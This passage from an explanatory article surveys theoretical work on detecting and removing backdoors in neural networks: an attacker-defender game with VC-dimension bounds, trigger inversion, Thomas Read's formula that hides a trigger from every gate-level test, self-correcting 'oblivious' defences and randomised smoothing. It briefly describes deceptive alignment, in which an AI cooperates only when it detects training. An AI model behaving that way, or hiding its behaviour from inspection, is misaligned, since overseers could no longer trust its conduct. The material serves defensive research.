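| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised most of their training examples under the hard rule, but this didn't help them with new ones.

Having labelled examples gives the defender a large advantage, since someone who has downloaded a model has no known triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO, the trigger inversion method from the IARPA programme, to propose likely triggers, and labelled them by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. The real trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So the argument removes the fear that a poisoned model might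 hide its rule cryptographically, but the investigator still has to find some triggers. Kaneko's claim also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Deciding whether a model has a backdoor can be infeasible, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which a defender receives one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The paper considers a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the networks with a given architecture.

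1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can examine the whole function and draw random inputs labelled by it.
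5. The defender accepts the input as ordinary or rejects it as a trigger.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. How much better a defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for the rest can give any single number either label. But none of them can label a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

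If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that they can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε)

where d is the VC dimension and c stays between two positive constants. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, d × ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, d × ε is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than guessing.

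The defender wins by relearning the function. They draw a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, use it to predict the label of the suspicious input, and repeat this many times. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer, they reject the input. With ε at one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and at most a 20% chance of containing one that the attacker altered, and the majority vote corrects for the samples that do.

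Random testing is unlikely to find rare triggers, but they are the easier case here because the defender already has the suspicious input. But the VC dimension of a large network can be enormous. If it were ten billion, the guarantee would be useful only against backdoors that changed far fewer than one input in ten billion, and each sample would need more than two billion inputs.

The relearning method for unlimited defenders takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions has an efficient defence whenever an efficient algorithm can learn it from random examples. They also prove that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, though their example is contrived.

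If certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against all polynomial-size circuits, which include essentially any computation that a program of reasonable size can do on inputs of a fixed length. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient defence can work on every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof, but they think a trained network could easily be obscure in a looser sense.

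### What the random trigger leaves out

Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, such as a yellow square or the year 2024. The game doesn't allow this because the defender could then face an impossible task. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that answers 1 only on x*, and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random input. Because f* no longer treats x* as an exception, the defender would receive the same kind of evidence in either case: a function that answers 1 on only one input, and an unrelated input to judge. The defender couldn't tell the two cases apart.

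The positive results therefore don't cover an attacker who starts with a particular trigger in mind, or a behaviour that arises without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. That trigger depends on the training data and the architecture rather than on a random choice, so a defence that relearns the function might learn the same behaviour again.

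### Why clearing each part does not clear the whole

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that inspects how a function reaches its answer. It applies to decision trees, which check one input bit at a time and branch left or right until they reach a leaf with the answer. The defender follows the suspicious input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

A leaf at depth k requires k bits to have particular values, so a uniformly random input reaches it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and one at depth m in the altered tree. The two trees also give different answers for every input that matches the trigger in all the bits checked on the two paths. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵐ⁾ of the total. If the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in 2⁶⁰, then k + m must be at least 60, so at least one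 of the two leaves is at depth 30 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree.

This method takes no longer than running the tree once, and it resembles the search for rare signals in chips. However, Christiano and colleagues' proof covers only uniformly random inputs, and the method relies on the rare behaviour appearing at a single leaf.

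They describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, in which no single part looks unusual. Here is a version with 41 input bits. The original formula answers 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The altered one calculates

s₁ = x₁
s_k = (s_{k−1} OR (x₄₁ AND x_k)) AND x_k, for k = 2 to 40

and answers with s₄₀. If x₄₁ is 1, each s_k from s₂ onwards just equals x_k, so the answer is x₄₀, as it should be. If x₄₁ is 0, s_k is 1 only if all of the first k bits are 1. The altered formula therefore gives a wrong answer on exactly one input, forty ones followed by a zero, which is one of about 2.2 trillion.

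The gates that check for the trigger when x₄₁ is 0 are used for ordinary computation when it is 1. As a result, on random inputs, every gate receives each of its four possible input patterns at least an eighth of the time. A tester could confirm that every AND gate and every OR gate works correctly, find no gate that is rarely active, and still miss the backdoor. Setting one of the s_k to 1 by hand can change the answer, but the same is true of gates in many harmless formulas. This backdoor escapes even a complete test of each gate, whereas the two-part trigger described earlier was hidden only from someone who changed one neuron at a time.

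The backdoor becomes visible if someone rewrites the formula as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₄₀) OR (x₄₀ AND x₄₁)

because the first bracket is 1 for only about one random input in a trillion. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might begin by rewriting the formula in this way. The example is a logical formula that someone designed, so it doesn't show that training produces such arrangements. It does show that a list of components that each passed a test can't amount to a proof about the network.

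### Removal without detection

A user doesn't need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can make the model harmless either way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 30 + 50, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 30 + 17 and 50 − 17. They then ask it to add the two answers, 47 and 33, which gives 80. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if the program always gets 30 + 50 wrong, because the user almost never asks it that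 question.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that predict a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for x*, their method picks two other points on a line through x*, each of which is a uniformly random input on its own. An accurate model can be badly wrong on only a few inputs, so its answers at both points are probably good. If the points are 2 and 4 units from x* in the same direction, and the answers are 14 and 18, the line through those answers gives 10 at x*. The method repeats this and takes the median.

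This method needs neither labelled data nor the model's weights, but it magnifies errors. In the basic version, with 100 input features, guaranteeing a prediction to within 1 requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 on nearly all inputs. A different method produces a whole clean model for tasks where the true labels are close to a function such as a shallow decision tree.

The guarantee requires the true labels to be close to a linear function, or to one of the other kinds the proofs cover, and the inputs to follow a suitable distribution. The only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the user can check with a few random samples. An attacker can choose which input to target, unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, but can't choose the task. It is hard to see what similarly simple rule would describe stop signs or conversations, and Goldwasser and colleagues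 call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

### Certified mitigation

Reese and colleagues say that most existing methods for repairing backdoored models are ad hoc and that adaptive attackers can easily break them. They contrast these with certified mitigation, which aims for a guarantee that holds across many kinds of attack. Their example is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise during training. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a version that adds noise when the model is used.

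In a simple form of this, the user classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the trigger moves the input by a distance of 0.1σ. The noisy copies with and without the trigger are then so similar that, whatever the network has learned, the trigger can change the share of copies given any label by at most about 4 percentage points. If the network labels 60% of the noisy copies of a clean image "stop sign", it will give at least 56% that label when the trigger is present.

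This guarantee depends on knowing a limit on how far the trigger moves the input. A user who has never seen the trigger has to guess that limit. If the trigger moves the input by 4σ, the shares can differ by up to 95 points and the guarantee is worthless. More noise would restore the guarantee, but could also make the model useless on clean inputs.

Even with the right limit, smoothing guarantees only that a small change to the input won't change the answer much, so the original answer may still be wrong. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues points out that an attacker who targets one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on everything close to it, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. The model would then give all the noisy copies of that input the same wrong label. The paper's method avoids this by querying the model at random points across the whole range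 of inputs, so it requires knowing how the labels at those points relate to the one the user wants.
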